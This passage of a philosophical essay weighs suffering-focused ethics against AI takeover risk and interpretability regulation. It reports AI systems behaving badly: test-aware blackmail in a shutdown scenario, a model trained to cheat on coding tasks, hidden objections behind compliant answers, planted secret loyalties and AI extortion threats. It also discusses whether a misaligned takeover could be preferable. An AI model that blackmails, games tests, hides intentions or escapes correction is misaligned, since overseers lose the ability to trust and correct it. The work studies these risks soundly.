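The first claim is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives. The second is that for any number of wonderful lives added to the world, adding enough lousy lives along with them would make the world worse overall.

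The first claim implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a million lousy ones, then a second would be no worse than another million, and so on. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten billion million lousy ones, which contradicts the first claim.

Suppose a trillion wonderful lives were added to the world. By the second claim, adding enough lousy lives along with them would make the whole addition bad. Replacing all those lousy lives with a single tortured life would make it even worse. So a trillion wonderful lives cannot make up for one tortured life, and the same reasoning works for any other number of wonderful lives.

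The proof also assumes that people can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent with each other, and that lives nobody can affect make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen thinks a person could reasonably give up the first assumption, but this would weaken the conclusion very little. The conclusion would then apply to ten billion tortured lives instead of one, and ten billion is one in 10^18 of the 10^28 future people expected on an estimate he cites.

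Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the lexical view, and people can avoid it by rejecting one of the two main claims. They could reject the first by holding that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, or the second by holding that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. One theory of the second kind gives every life a score for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and a separate score for minor pleasures and pains that is used only to break ties. Lousy lives score zero on deep goods, so no number of them could outweigh a life that scores well on those goods.

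That choice affects how someone judges the present world. Most sentient animals live briefly, and Mogensen thinks many of their lives may fall just short of being worth living. If enough lousy lives can outweigh any amount of good, the suffering of so many animals could easily make the world bad overall. Under the two-score theory, that suffering could not outweigh the best human lives, provided the animals' lives are no worse than lousy.

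### Buying bliss with torment

A more direct argument relies on people's feelings about a single victim. In Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas," everyone in a joyful city knows that their happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Most accept the bargain, but a few leave the city and never return. Readers who sympathize with those who leave may conclude that no amount of joy can make up for the child's suffering.

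Mogensen thinks the reaction comes from a different belief, that it is wrong to use an innocent person as a means to other people's happiness. People who leave the city don't help the child, but they stop taking part in the wrong. To test this, he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's joy doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that joy. In this version, he no longer has the intuition that the child must come first. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, considering a similar story by William James, reports that he still has the intuition when nobody benefits from the suffering. So the case gives some support for putting more weight on suffering, but only for people who share Mayerfeld's reaction.

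A choice about one's own life doesn't involve exploiting anyone else. Suppose someone were offered seventy years of the worst possible torture, followed by as many years of bliss as they like. If they would refuse however long the bliss lasted, they have a reason to accept a lexical view. But few people can imagine either the torture or the bliss well. Language and memory convey extreme pain poorly, so people who are comfortable may underestimate how bad it is. People in agony, though, may be unable to think about anything except making it stop, so their refusal isn't clearly a better guide.

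### Empty worlds and sharp thresholds

Strong suffering-focused views can imply that an empty world is better than a nearly perfect one. On the lexical view, it would be better for nobody to exist than for a trillion people to flourish while one more person is tortured for their whole life. If only suffering counts, even a single headache in an otherwise perfect world would make an empty world better. Critics have objected since 1958 that someone who aimed only to minimize suffering ought to end all sentient life at once if they could, and many philosophers think this refutes the view. Giving suffering a fixed 100 times the weight of happiness avoids these implications, because the happiness of a trillion people would easily outweigh one tortured life.

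Mogensen calls the apparent support for extinction the greatest drawback of the lexical view, and he offers two replies. One is that its defenders could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. The view would then no longer imply that extinction is better than the nearly perfect world, but it would also have little bearing on most of the suffering that worries pessimists. In a future with 10^19 miserable minds, suffering at the threshold would have to be very extreme for none of them to experience it.

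He also replies that the lexical view ranks outcomes and doesn't tell anyone what to do, so someone could believe that an empty world would be better and still have strong reasons to preserve humanity. This is a good answer for a person who thinks morality includes duties to other people as well as good results, but it doesn't help a legislator who has decided to vote for whatever has the best expected outcome.

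Defenders can add that nearly everyone would prefer extinction to some futures. If the only alternative were endless torture for a thousand people and no happiness for anyone, a symmetric utilitarian would choose extinction too. This makes it less shocking that a moral view could favor extinction, but it doesn't explain why extinction would be better than a nearly perfect world.

Lexical thresholds have their own problem, which *Against negative utilitarianism* illustrates with the example of someone scalded by boiling water. As the water is made gradually cooler, the pain shrinks to a slight inconvenience. If no amount of inconvenience can outweigh the scalding, there must be a threshold temperature somewhere in between. One person's pain just above that temperature would be worse than the slightly milder pain of a trillion people just below it.

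The threshold may seem less arbitrary if the happiness needed to make up for a pain rises more and more steeply as the pain approaches it. Pains just below the threshold would then already require astronomical amounts of happiness. But enough happiness could still make up for a trillion of those pains, while no amount could make up for one pain just above the threshold.

Ajantaival prefers a gradual threshold to a sharp one. He suggests that bearable suffering shades into unbearable suffering over a range, and that only suffering beyond the upper end of that range takes absolute priority over wholly bearable suffering. This fits how people use words like "unbearable," though a critic can still ask how neighboring levels of suffering within the range compare.

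Knutsson (2016), replying to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay against negative utilitarianism, points to a version of the view in which extra happiness adds less and less value as the total grows. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than 500 points, enough of it could outweigh suffering worth −499 but not suffering worth −501, even though the two are almost equally bad. This version therefore doesn't need a point on the scale of pain where suffering suddenly becomes much worse.

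The drawback is that the value of a happy life would depend on how many other happy people had ever lived, including in the distant past. Mogensen quotes Parfit's objection to such theories: "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

Anyone who believes that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as a lifetime of torture has to explain where the line falls, so they face the threshold problem whether or not they reject the symmetric view. This makes it a weaker objection to suffering-focused views than the empty world, which most people's everyday beliefs don't imply.

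### Whether the intuition is a mistake about scale

Scope neglect is the tendency to react similarly to a large number and a vastly larger one. A person who tries to imagine a trillion happy lives may picture a crowded stadium, then decide that the crowd's happiness can't make up for one person's torture. If so, her feeling that no amount of happiness would be enough may only reflect that she never imagined a trillion lives.

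People who give suffering more weight reply that imagination fails for suffering too, since nobody can picture the 100 billion tormented people in the example of the Very Repugnant Conclusion above. They also suspect that everyday trade-offs exaggerate how well happiness makes up for suffering. A holiday may seem worth a miserable flight partly because it relieves months of stress, in which case some of its value lies in reducing suffering.

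Scope neglect weakens the lexical view most, because the claim that no amount of happiness could be enough requires judging amounts far beyond what people can imagine. It gives much less reason to doubt that an hour of agony is 10 or even 100 times as bad as an hour of joy is good, since people can judge that by thinking about their own lives. A factor of 100 would be enough to reduce the value of the legislators' future to zero.

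### Suffering-focused people who favor human survival

Future pessimism depends on forecasts as well as values. A symmetric utilitarian who expects 1,000 units of happiness and 1,500 units of suffering is a pessimist, with a total of −500. Someone who weights suffering 50 times as heavily, but expects 1,000 units of happiness and only 10 units of suffering, is an optimist, with a total of +500.

Even a suffering-focused pessimist can want humanity to keep control, if a takeover would be worse. The legislator who weights suffering at 200 values a human-controlled future at −1,000. If he learns that a takeover would leave 20 units of severe suffering and no happiness, he will value that outcome at −4,000, so cutting its chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (−1,000 + 4,000) = +30 to him. For his colleague, who uses a weight of 1, the same cut is worth only 0.01 × (990 + 20) = +10.1.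 He then has more reason than she does to support the bill, which he had opposed in order to prevent suffering.

If a takeover instead left 5 units of suffering, a human-controlled future would contain 1,000 more units of happiness and 5 more units of suffering. The two outcomes would be equally good if a unit of suffering counted 200 times as much as a unit of happiness (1,000 ÷ 5). The weight given to suffering can change whether the bill does more good than harm only when one outcome has both more happiness and more suffering than the other.

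A legislator with a lexical view would ignore the happiness and compare only the extreme suffering. If all the suffering in these examples were extreme, she would vote for the bill when a takeover would leave 20 units of suffering and against it when a takeover would leave 5.

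## What misaligned AI would leave in humanity's place

Premise 4 of the legislator's argument is that a human-controlled future may be no better than the alternative. Someone who expects a human-controlled future to be good can treat an AI takeover as simply the loss of that future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction, as futures worth roughly zero. A pessimist who accepted that figure would have to treat the takeovers the bill prevents as a reason to oppose it.

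If a pandemic killed everyone, the value of the future might be about zero, since the region of space humans could have settled might stay empty. But an AI that displaced humanity would probably expand across space itself, because more matter and energy would help it reach almost any ambitious goal. The pessimist therefore has to compare a future in which humans settle space with one in which AI does.

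### When a pessimist should prefer human survival

DiGiovanni's 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz contains a simple condition for people who think human expansion into space would do more harm than good. Let D be the harm that human expansion would do. If humans die out, other agents expand with probability p, and their expansion does x times as much harm. The expected harm is then D if humans survive and p × x × D if they don't. Preventing extinction is better when D is less than p × x × D, which means

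x > 1/p.

Suppose a pandemic drives humanity extinct, and the probability p that other agents take our place is 0.1. These agents might be aliens, or a new civilization descended from animals that survived on Earth, which would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve. They would have to do more than ten times as much harm as humans before a pessimist should want to prevent the pandemic for the sake of the far future. If the harm D that humans would do is 100 and the newcomers are five times as harmful, the expected harm after extinction is only 0.1 × 5 × 100 = 50, compared with 100 if humanity survives.

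DiGiovanni notes that a new species on Earth would probably need millions of years to reach our level of technology and aliens might need billions, so either could settle less of the region than humans could. If they reached only half of it, they would have to do more than twenty times as much harm per galaxy.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that pessimists should expect other civilizations to be worse than ours. The values we would hold after long reflection probably depend partly on human culture and brains, so they should overlap more with our descendants' values than with those of aliens. This gives us a reason to think x is above 1, but little reason to think it is above 10.

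Misaligned AI changes the calculation because p is close to 1. It would also inherit human technology, so it could start expanding immediately. If p is 0.95, x has to exceed only about 1.05, so the question is essentially whether misaligned AI would do more harm than humans.

DiGiovanni's condition assumes that humans who survive will expand. If they expand only with probability h, the condition becomes x > h/p. With h at 0.6 and p at 0.95, preventing a takeover is better whenever x is above about 0.63. A pessimist could then think AI somewhat less harmful than humans and still want to prevent a takeover, because AI is more likely to expand.

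### Why AI might cause more suffering than humans

Human empathy has causes that an AI might lack. Tomasik (2014) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that raising children probably helped empathy evolve. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI with no rivals would have no practical need to care about anyone else. If fear made its workers more useful, nothing would stop it from frightening them, whereas a company run by humans might face objections from customers, employees or regulators.

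Tomasik thinks robots that avoid danger roughly as animals do might feel something like stress or fear. The AI could switch off physical pain in a robot it wanted to sacrifice. But a robot intelligent enough to care about its task might still be distressed at failing, much as a person can suffer over a ruined project without being physically hurt.

A misaligned AI could do more harm through its research than through its factories. Sotala and Gloor describe Bostrom's worry that an AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study their psychology in various situations, and then destroy them. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent species appear elsewhere. An accurate simulation could repeat the suffering of every animal that starved or was eaten alive.

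A rough model may not be enough for such research. Tomasik cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to learn what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step. But Tomasik adds that simulating a planet in full physical detail seems to require a computer at least as large as the planet, so even a very powerful AI would have to simplify most of what it modeled. This is only partly reassuring, because the AI would still model in detail whatever it most wanted to understand, which would be the animals if it was studying evolution.

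AI systems might also cause suffering in conflicts with each other, through the same threats and failed bargains that could occur between human powers. But an AI that wanted only paperclips would not give in to a threat to torture digital minds, so such threats would more likely target an alien civilization or an AI that people still controlled.

### Why AI might cause less

Many people would like to fill the galaxy with life, and a pessimist fears that some of that life would be miserable. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would create minds only when it needed them, and Tomasik suspects that it would need few once its factories were running. Simple machines could repeat the same steps for millions of years with no hunger or predators and few accidents, while a small number of intelligent supervisors dealt with anything unexpected.

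Those supervisors might not be conscious either. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who notes that human consciousness is associated with new tasks that demand attention, while an experienced driver on a familiar road relies mostly on unconscious processing. A superintelligent AI might find almost everything familiar. *Losing the Future*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly that human minds work in only one of many possible ways, so a particular feature of them will probably survive into the distant future only if something wants it there.

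This argument is stronger for feelings that closely resemble ours than for suffering in general. An AI designing workers from scratch would be unlikely to recreate grief, but it might still need a signal that made a worker stop whatever it was doing to escape damage, and no one knows whether such a signal would hurt.

Factory farming may be a poor guide to how a misaligned AI would treat people who survived a takeover. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that farmed animals suffer because they are useful, and that an AI with fully developed technology would have no use for humans. It could ignore or kill them, but it would gain nothing by caging them. This argument is much less reassuring about workers the AI designed for itself, since they would exist because they were useful.

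A misaligned AI would probably also be less cruel than the cruelest people. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* observes that people took pride in conquering and dominating others for much of history, and that they still want things such as high rank, which require someone else to rank lower. Tomasik expects humans to be more empathetic and more sadistic than most AI systems. An AI that only wanted a criminal out of the way would have no reason to keep him alive and punish him for a million years.

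These reasons are most convincing for an AI with a simple goal. Paperclips are a convenient example because a finished paperclip needs no further computation. Tomasik doubts that a real rogue AI would have a single goal that clear, and some goals would require it to keep running complicated programs forever. If those programs were conscious, the AI could create as many minds as humans would have.

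Consciousness can also reverse the usual argument for making AI share human values. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* examines whether aligned AI systems are more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious, and argues that this link needs to be proven rather than assumed. If it holds, someone who expects most conscious lives to be happy would have a good reason to favor alignment, while someone who expects most of them to be miserable would conclude the opposite.

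### Two opposed verdicts

Tomasik tried to compare the two futures item by item. He invented the figures below, in arbitrary units, with suffering as negative and prevented suffering as positive. The totals add up his items, with his two entries for wild animals combined.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and internal programs that suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
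| Extreme projects that humans would consider crazy | −10 | |
| Wild animals, preserved or simulated | | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

On these figures, x is 210 ÷ 228.2, or about 0.92, so a rogue AI would cause slightly less suffering than an AI inspired by human values. The largest difference comes from simulations that people would run because they enjoyed or valued them. Tomasik doesn't expect most of these to contain intense suffering, but there could be so many that a small share of horrific ones, such as violent games with conscious monsters, would matter a great deal.

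Small changes can reverse the result. If the last item in the human column were +70 instead of +50, the human total would be −208.2 and x would be slightly above 1. The AI's goal could matter much more. Tomasik considers an AI whose goal is to minimize something, such as cancer, and which would therefore prefer to shrink the universe. He would then replace its −100 with perhaps +50, which brings its total to −60 and x down to about 0.26. He warns that his analysis has huge error bars, and the table is more useful as a list of considerations than as a measurement.

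DiGiovanni refers readers to Tomasik's essay and reaches a similar verdict. He very tentatively finds it plausible that unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Because he relies on Tomasik's analysis, his verdict isn't independent evidence.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree. They believe nearly all moral views would prefer expansion guided by human values to expansion by an AI with arbitrary ones. They think reducing the risk of extinction from misaligned AI is probably good even for the person least likely to care about preventing extinction, someone who focuses on suffering, has unusual values and does not expect to change her mind. Their reason is that the AI would colonize space too. They quote Gloor, who considered most work against extinction unpromising for people who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes, but made an exception for AI alignment.

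Their reason, that a misaligned AI would also colonize space, shows only that p is high, but the sceptic also needs x to be high enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model of expansion by non-human civilizations helps to show what x depends on. It assumes that the other civilization would create less happiness per unit of suffering than humans would, and less happiness and suffering in total.

To apply the model to AI with invented numbers, suppose that human expansion would produce 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, for a total of −20. That is two-thirds of a unit of happiness for each unit of suffering, and the AI might produce only one-third. If the AI's future contained half as much feeling overall, or 50 units, it would have 12.5 units of happiness and 37.5 of suffering, for a total of −25, which is worse than the human future. If it contained a fifth as much, it would have 5 units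 of happiness and 15 of suffering, for a total of −10, which is better.

An AI that cares less than humans do about how minds feel can still do less harm, if it creates few enough of them. Which future a pessimist would prefer also depends on why they are pessimistic. In the case with 50 units, a person who weighs happiness and suffering equally would rather humans kept control, because −20 is better than −25. A person who counts only suffering would prefer the AI, because 37.5 units of suffering is less than 60.

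Neither verdict has enough support for the legislator to rely on it. The uncertainty is enough to support premise 4, but not to show that she should prefer a takeover.

She may also think that other things matter besides what happens to the galaxies afterward. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether such an extinction would be bad and distinguishes three main positions in the ethics of extinction. On one, the equivalence view, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how bad the way it comes about is. Someone who holds this view would condemn an AI that killed eight billion people, no matter how little suffering it caused in the next billion years.

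An AI that adopted the values most people hold today might also escape human control, a case that Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, consider overlooked. This future fits neither column of Tomasik's table, because the AI would share humanity's values but nobody could stop it, as with a rogue AI.

### Near misses

The comparison so far has left out misaligned AI whose goals partly resemble ours. A near miss is an AI aligned closely enough with human values to create or preserve minds, but wrong in a way that makes them suffer. It could be worse than either a paperclip maker or an AI that people fully control.

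On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives an example of a message that did harm because it was almost right. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the IT staff about a suspicious email that appeared to come from Google. A staff member meant to call it "illegitimate" but left out two letters and wrote "legitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account. Gibberish would have done no damage, because nobody would have acted on it.

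In a toy example that Tomasik calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of what humans value, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then works to create whatever people consider worst. A more accurate description makes the outcome worse, because the AI can aim more precisely at what they most want to avoid.

In his other example, the mistake is less dramatic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures have severe depression or other mental illnesses. This might happen if engineers taught the AI to recognize happiness from what people say about their lives. The AI could then look for the design that gives the right answers using the fewest resources. It might settle on a simplified human mind that says it is happy whenever anyone asks, but in which a bad mood never fades, and make a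 trillion copies of it.

The goal is wrong by very little, since what people say about their happiness is usually good evidence of how they feel. But every copy has the same defect. Compare this with two other futures, again with invented numbers:

- A paperclip AI builds a billion workers, and a tenth of them suffer. That is 100 million suffering minds.
- The near-miss AI produces a trillion suffering minds.
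- An AI under human control builds the same faulty mind, but people examine the first thousand copies and correct the design before it makes a trillion more. Even so, one in a thousand of the corrected minds has a miserable life, which makes about a billion suffering minds.

The near miss would create 10,000 times as many suffering minds as the paperclip AI, and human control would create ten times as many. Someone who counts only suffering would therefore rank the paperclip AI first, while someone who weighs happiness equally would rank human control first by a wide margin, but both would rank the near miss last.

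Sotala and Gloor describe another way an AI could get human values mostly right. An AI that learns our values from the historical record might give too much weight to beliefs people have since abandoned. In Victorian London, some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that kept acting on such a belief would be following a value that humans once held.

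Tomasik compares the danger of near misses to the Laffer curve, which shows that a government collects no revenue if it taxes income at 0 or 100 percent, and collects the most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, an AI's goals would be so far from ours that a near miss would be very unlikely. With perfect alignment research, there would be no error left to cause one. In between, progress raises the danger to a peak and then lowers it. Nobody knows whether AI development is now before or after the peak.

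The curve shows only the danger from near misses, and Tomasik doubts that near misses would be worse overall than other misaligned AI. An AI that had learned most of our values might prevent the worst agony, such as torture, while a paperclip AI would run any simulation it found useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that most of what it created felt nothing.

#### Would anyone make such a mistake, or fail to fix it?

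Tomasik accepts that safeguards would help prevent a flipped sign. Computers already use memory that detects and corrects random errors, and separate teams could each write down the AI's goals and compare the results. But he argues that the probability of a flip may have to be extraordinarily low before someone who wants to reduce suffering can ignore it. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and SignFlip would create the maximum possible, then teaching an AI to oppose suffering can remove at most that millionth. A chance of SignFlip greater than one in a million would therefore make the attempt harmful in expectation.

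Tomasik calls that calculation simplistic, and its result depends heavily on two numbers, both guesses about outcomes nobody has observed. If the default future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering instead of a millionth, SignFlip would have to be a thousand times more likely to matter as much. The calculation explains why he takes unlikely errors seriously, but it doesn't establish that alignment work does more harm than good.

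The more ordinary mistake is harder to rule out, because a developer may not find a subtle flaw in an AI's idea of happiness until the AI has built something. In the example above, though, people prevented almost all of the harm because they could inspect the first copies. Tomasik agrees that this danger is smaller if humans successfully control the AI, since they should notice the problem and fix it. A near miss, in which the AI's goals are close to ours, becomes a catastrophe when nobody can correct those goals any longer. The AI would probably understand that its makers had meant something else, but it might pursue its own goals anyway.

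Progress in alignment could therefore raise the danger of a near miss if it makes an AI's goals more human but leaves the AI impossible to correct. Making an AI easier to correct lowers that danger however close its goals are to ours.

Developers could also choose designs that would do less harm if they failed. Sotala and Gloor discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not make it pursue the things people dread most. They also suggest a modest fallback goal that would take over if the main one failed a safety check. But they warn against a fallback goal of reducing suffering, because a rival AI could then create suffering to extort the AI that held it. DiGiovanni considers research on designs that lower the risk of near misses one of the more robust ways to reduce s-risks, partly because such targeted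 work has fewer other effects on the future.

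## How the requirement could raise or lower suffering in other ways

An understanding requirement would also affect how people treat digital minds, how AI systems behave in conflicts, and who builds the most powerful models. For a pessimist, these side effects could matter more than the change in extinction risk. If the requirement raises the chance of human control from 80 to 85 percent, it changes who is in control in 5 futures out of 100, while a change in how humans use their control would affect all 85 futures in which they have it.

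### Evidence about whether models feel anything

A law meant to detect dangerous goals would push companies to look inside their models, and some of the same methods could help show whether a model has experiences. Asking the model isn't enough, because it learned to write from people who describe their feelings, and its developer then trained it in how to talk about itself.

The most relevant results so far come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026). According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a small shared workspace that many of those processes can use. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, wanted to know whether the company's Claude models had developed anything similar.

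Researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to write that word now or later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. The lens lets researchers turn the activity at any stage of processing into a list of words the model is ready to use, whether or not it ever writes them.

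The J-space works much like a workspace. When researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. When they suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently, but its score on multi-step problems fell almost to zero, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

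In an experiment that bears more directly on suffering, researchers found out which of two outcomes Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then made it begin its answer by choosing the other. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88 percent of cases the model argued for the choice they had forced on it. When they made it begin with a factual error, or with a preference that was obviously wrong for somebody else, it defended the error only 3 percent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues describe the "BUT" as an objection that the model does not voice, so the model would seem willing to a company that read only its answers.

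The J-space is evidence of what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that a system can report information and reason with it. The researchers take no position on whether the model has phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, and the experiment doesn't show that objecting feels like anything.

Anthropic also published outside experts' responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, believe that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. They therefore think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness. But they note that it has no body to send signals of pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of its conversations.

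In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the moral status of AI, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced. But they think the results should only modestly raise the probability that these models have experiences, because experience might require living cells or a body, and because they aren't yet convinced that the J-space forms a single unified stream.

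A modest increase can still matter. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a method in which each piece of evidence changes the probability of consciousness without settling the question. Suppose the legislator starts with a 10 percent chance that current models have experiences, and thinks a workspace is twice as likely in a model that has them as in one that doesn't. Finding one would raise her estimate to (0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18 percent. She still wouldn't know whether the experiences were pleasant or unpleasant. Butlin and his co-authors point out that thinking something is bad doesn't itself feel bad, so the "BUT" could be a thought without distress.

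Anthropic did this research without being legally required to, so a requirement might make more difference at companies that would otherwise do none. It could also give outsiders better evidence. The report on the Digital Consciousness Model notes that outside researchers can't inspect the internals of the latest models, and that findings about last year's open models may not hold for today's. A law that required fresh evidence about each new model and let regulators see it would help with both problems. But if the law tested only for safety, a developer could comply by showing that the "BUT" posed no danger, without investigating whether it was painful.

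Better evidence wouldn't protect digital minds unless people acted on it. Evidence that fish feel pain hasn't stopped fish farming from growing. Evidence of suffering would probably help most when an owner could fix the problem cheaply. The evidence could also give false reassurance, because an owner could present a J-space with no unhappy words in it as proof that a worker was content. The lens can detect only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it might miss a kind of distress that has no single-item match.

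### Catching models that would threaten or retaliate

Some of the worst futures involve AI systems that make threats and carry them out. If developers had to understand a model before deploying it, they might find such a tendency while they could still remove it.

Anthropic has tested for something close to this. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. It never blackmails the executive, so it passes the test. But before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space, along with "leverage" and "blackmail" as it read about the affair. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to suspecting a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A regulator who relied on the model's behavior in the original test would have missed this.

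The lens also worked on models with planted faults. Researchers had trained one model in a way that made it cheat on coding tasks and misbehave more broadly. When it began answering ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud". Later safety training made the model behave well in chat-style tests and made those words less common, but did not eliminate them.

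Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch every dangerous plan. Well-practiced tasks bypass the J-space, so a bad habit that training had reinforced often enough might bypass it too. They also didn't look for vindictiveness, such as a willingness to give up resources just to make an enemy suffer. If an owner wants an AI system that makes threats, understanding the system won't stop him from using it.

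Better understanding could also change the outcome of conflicts between rivals who inspect each other's systems. In the earlier example, a ruler carried out her threat to torture simulated people one time in five because she didn't know how much her neighbor cared about them. If she could inspect the AI system that bargained for him, she would know how much he cared. She could then demand just under 50 units if he cared a great deal and just under 20 if he cared less, and he would agree either way.

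Nobody would be tortured, but her expected gain would rise from 23 to nearly 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44, so more rulers might try the same thing. The neighbor would be safer only if inspection also let him prove that his system would never pay. Whether understanding makes threats rarer therefore depends on what each side can see and commit to.

### Time to agree on how to treat digital minds

Anthropic writes that deciding whether it is acceptable to build systems with experiences would require input from scientists, philosophers, religious leaders, governments and the public. It thinks people should start considering the question now. Requiring developers to understand models before scaling them could give people more time if it delayed the models most likely to have experiences.

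The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected digital minds to have an enormous capacity for welfare within five years of the first one, but thought public support for basic protections might take up to ten. If both forecasts are right, owners could run enormous numbers of digital minds for several years under few constraints. A three-year delay might shorten that period if people used the time to settle what they owed to digital minds.

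The delay would have to be much longer than the recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which lasted days or weeks. That is too short for a legislature to write a law on digital minds, let alone for public attitudes to change. A long delay could also lead to bad laws. Companies that sell digital companions might spend the time lobbying for a law that treats the companions as property, which would be harder to repeal once whole industries depended on it.

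A rule against training more powerful models also wouldn't stop anyone from running more copies of existing ones. Suppose a company had planned to use 400,000 chips to train its next model. If the rule forbids the training, the company may use those chips to run its current model for more customers. If the current model can suffer, the delay would increase suffering in the short run.

Delaying more powerful AI would also affect farm animals. If that AI would have made cell-grown meat cheap, each year of delay could mean another year of slaughter at roughly today's scale. If it would mainly have made factory farms more efficient, the delay could spare some animals. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

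### More control for owners and rulers

Methods for reading a model can also help people change it. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and asked it to reflect on what it was doing. They then trained it to give reflections based on Anthropic's ethical principles, without training its behavior in the tasks. The model still became more honest, and its score on a deception test fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space. When the researchers suppressed a set of ethics-related patterns, the score rose to 0.23, which suggests that these patterns caused much of the improvement.

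An owner might use the same technique to make a digital worker more obedient, by training it to reflect that its own preferences don't matter. The "BUT" might then disappear from its J-space. If the objection had come with distress, the owner wouldn't know whether he had removed the distress or only the sign of it. A kinder owner could use similar methods to find out what distressed the worker and change its design. Whether the technique reduced suffering or hid it would depend largely on the owner's motives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, includes malicious exploitation among the risks of such methods.

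Reliable control would also help a dictator keep his orders in force long after his death. But the same inspections could help keep him from taking power, because a regulator who could find secret loyalties, like those planted in some of the *AuditBench* models, might stop him from using them to seize control of a government. This protection would fail if the regulator answered to the person who wanted the loyalty there.

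The requirement's effect on suffering depends on who can inspect the models. If only a company's leaders and one government agency could look inside the most powerful models, they would gain control without facing much scrutiny. Giving courts, rival parties and independent researchers access too would make secret loyalties harder to hide, but the methods for changing models would also reach more people who might misuse them.

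### Advantage to less careful developers

Developers not covered by the law could catch up while those covered by it worked to meet the standard. This would affect the risk of takeover, and the developers who gained ground might also treat digital minds worse.

Suppose developers covered by the law would run 80 percent of all digital minds, with 1 percent of those minds miserable, and other developers would run the remaining 20 percent, with 5 percent miserable. Overall, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 percent would be miserable. If the law reduced the covered developers' share to 60 percent, the figure would rise to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 percent. Even if the law also ended all misery among the minds run by covered developers, the figure would be 2 percent, still higher than the 1.8 percent without the law.

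These numbers are based on the assumption that developers who are careful about safety also treat digital minds better. There is only a little evidence for that. Anthropic, the only leading company Caviola and Saad knew of that had publicly taken the possibility of digital minds seriously, also does a lot of safety research, but one company is weak evidence about the others. A government project not covered by the law might also have less commercial reason to exploit digital workers.

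A closer race could also make conflict more likely. If one company or country would otherwise have had a long lead, the law might leave several rivals with roughly equal power, each with AI systems that could threaten the others. Equal rivals could also restrain one another, so the danger would depend on whether they reached an agreement in time. The law would add less to this risk if the countries with the strongest developers adopted similar rules together.

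Complying would also take up researchers' time. Barez and his co-authors list opportunity costs among the risks of research on internal mechanisms. An expert who spends a year explaining how a model does arithmetic can't spend that year studying whether it suffers or how it would bargain with a rival.

### Near misses from partial understanding

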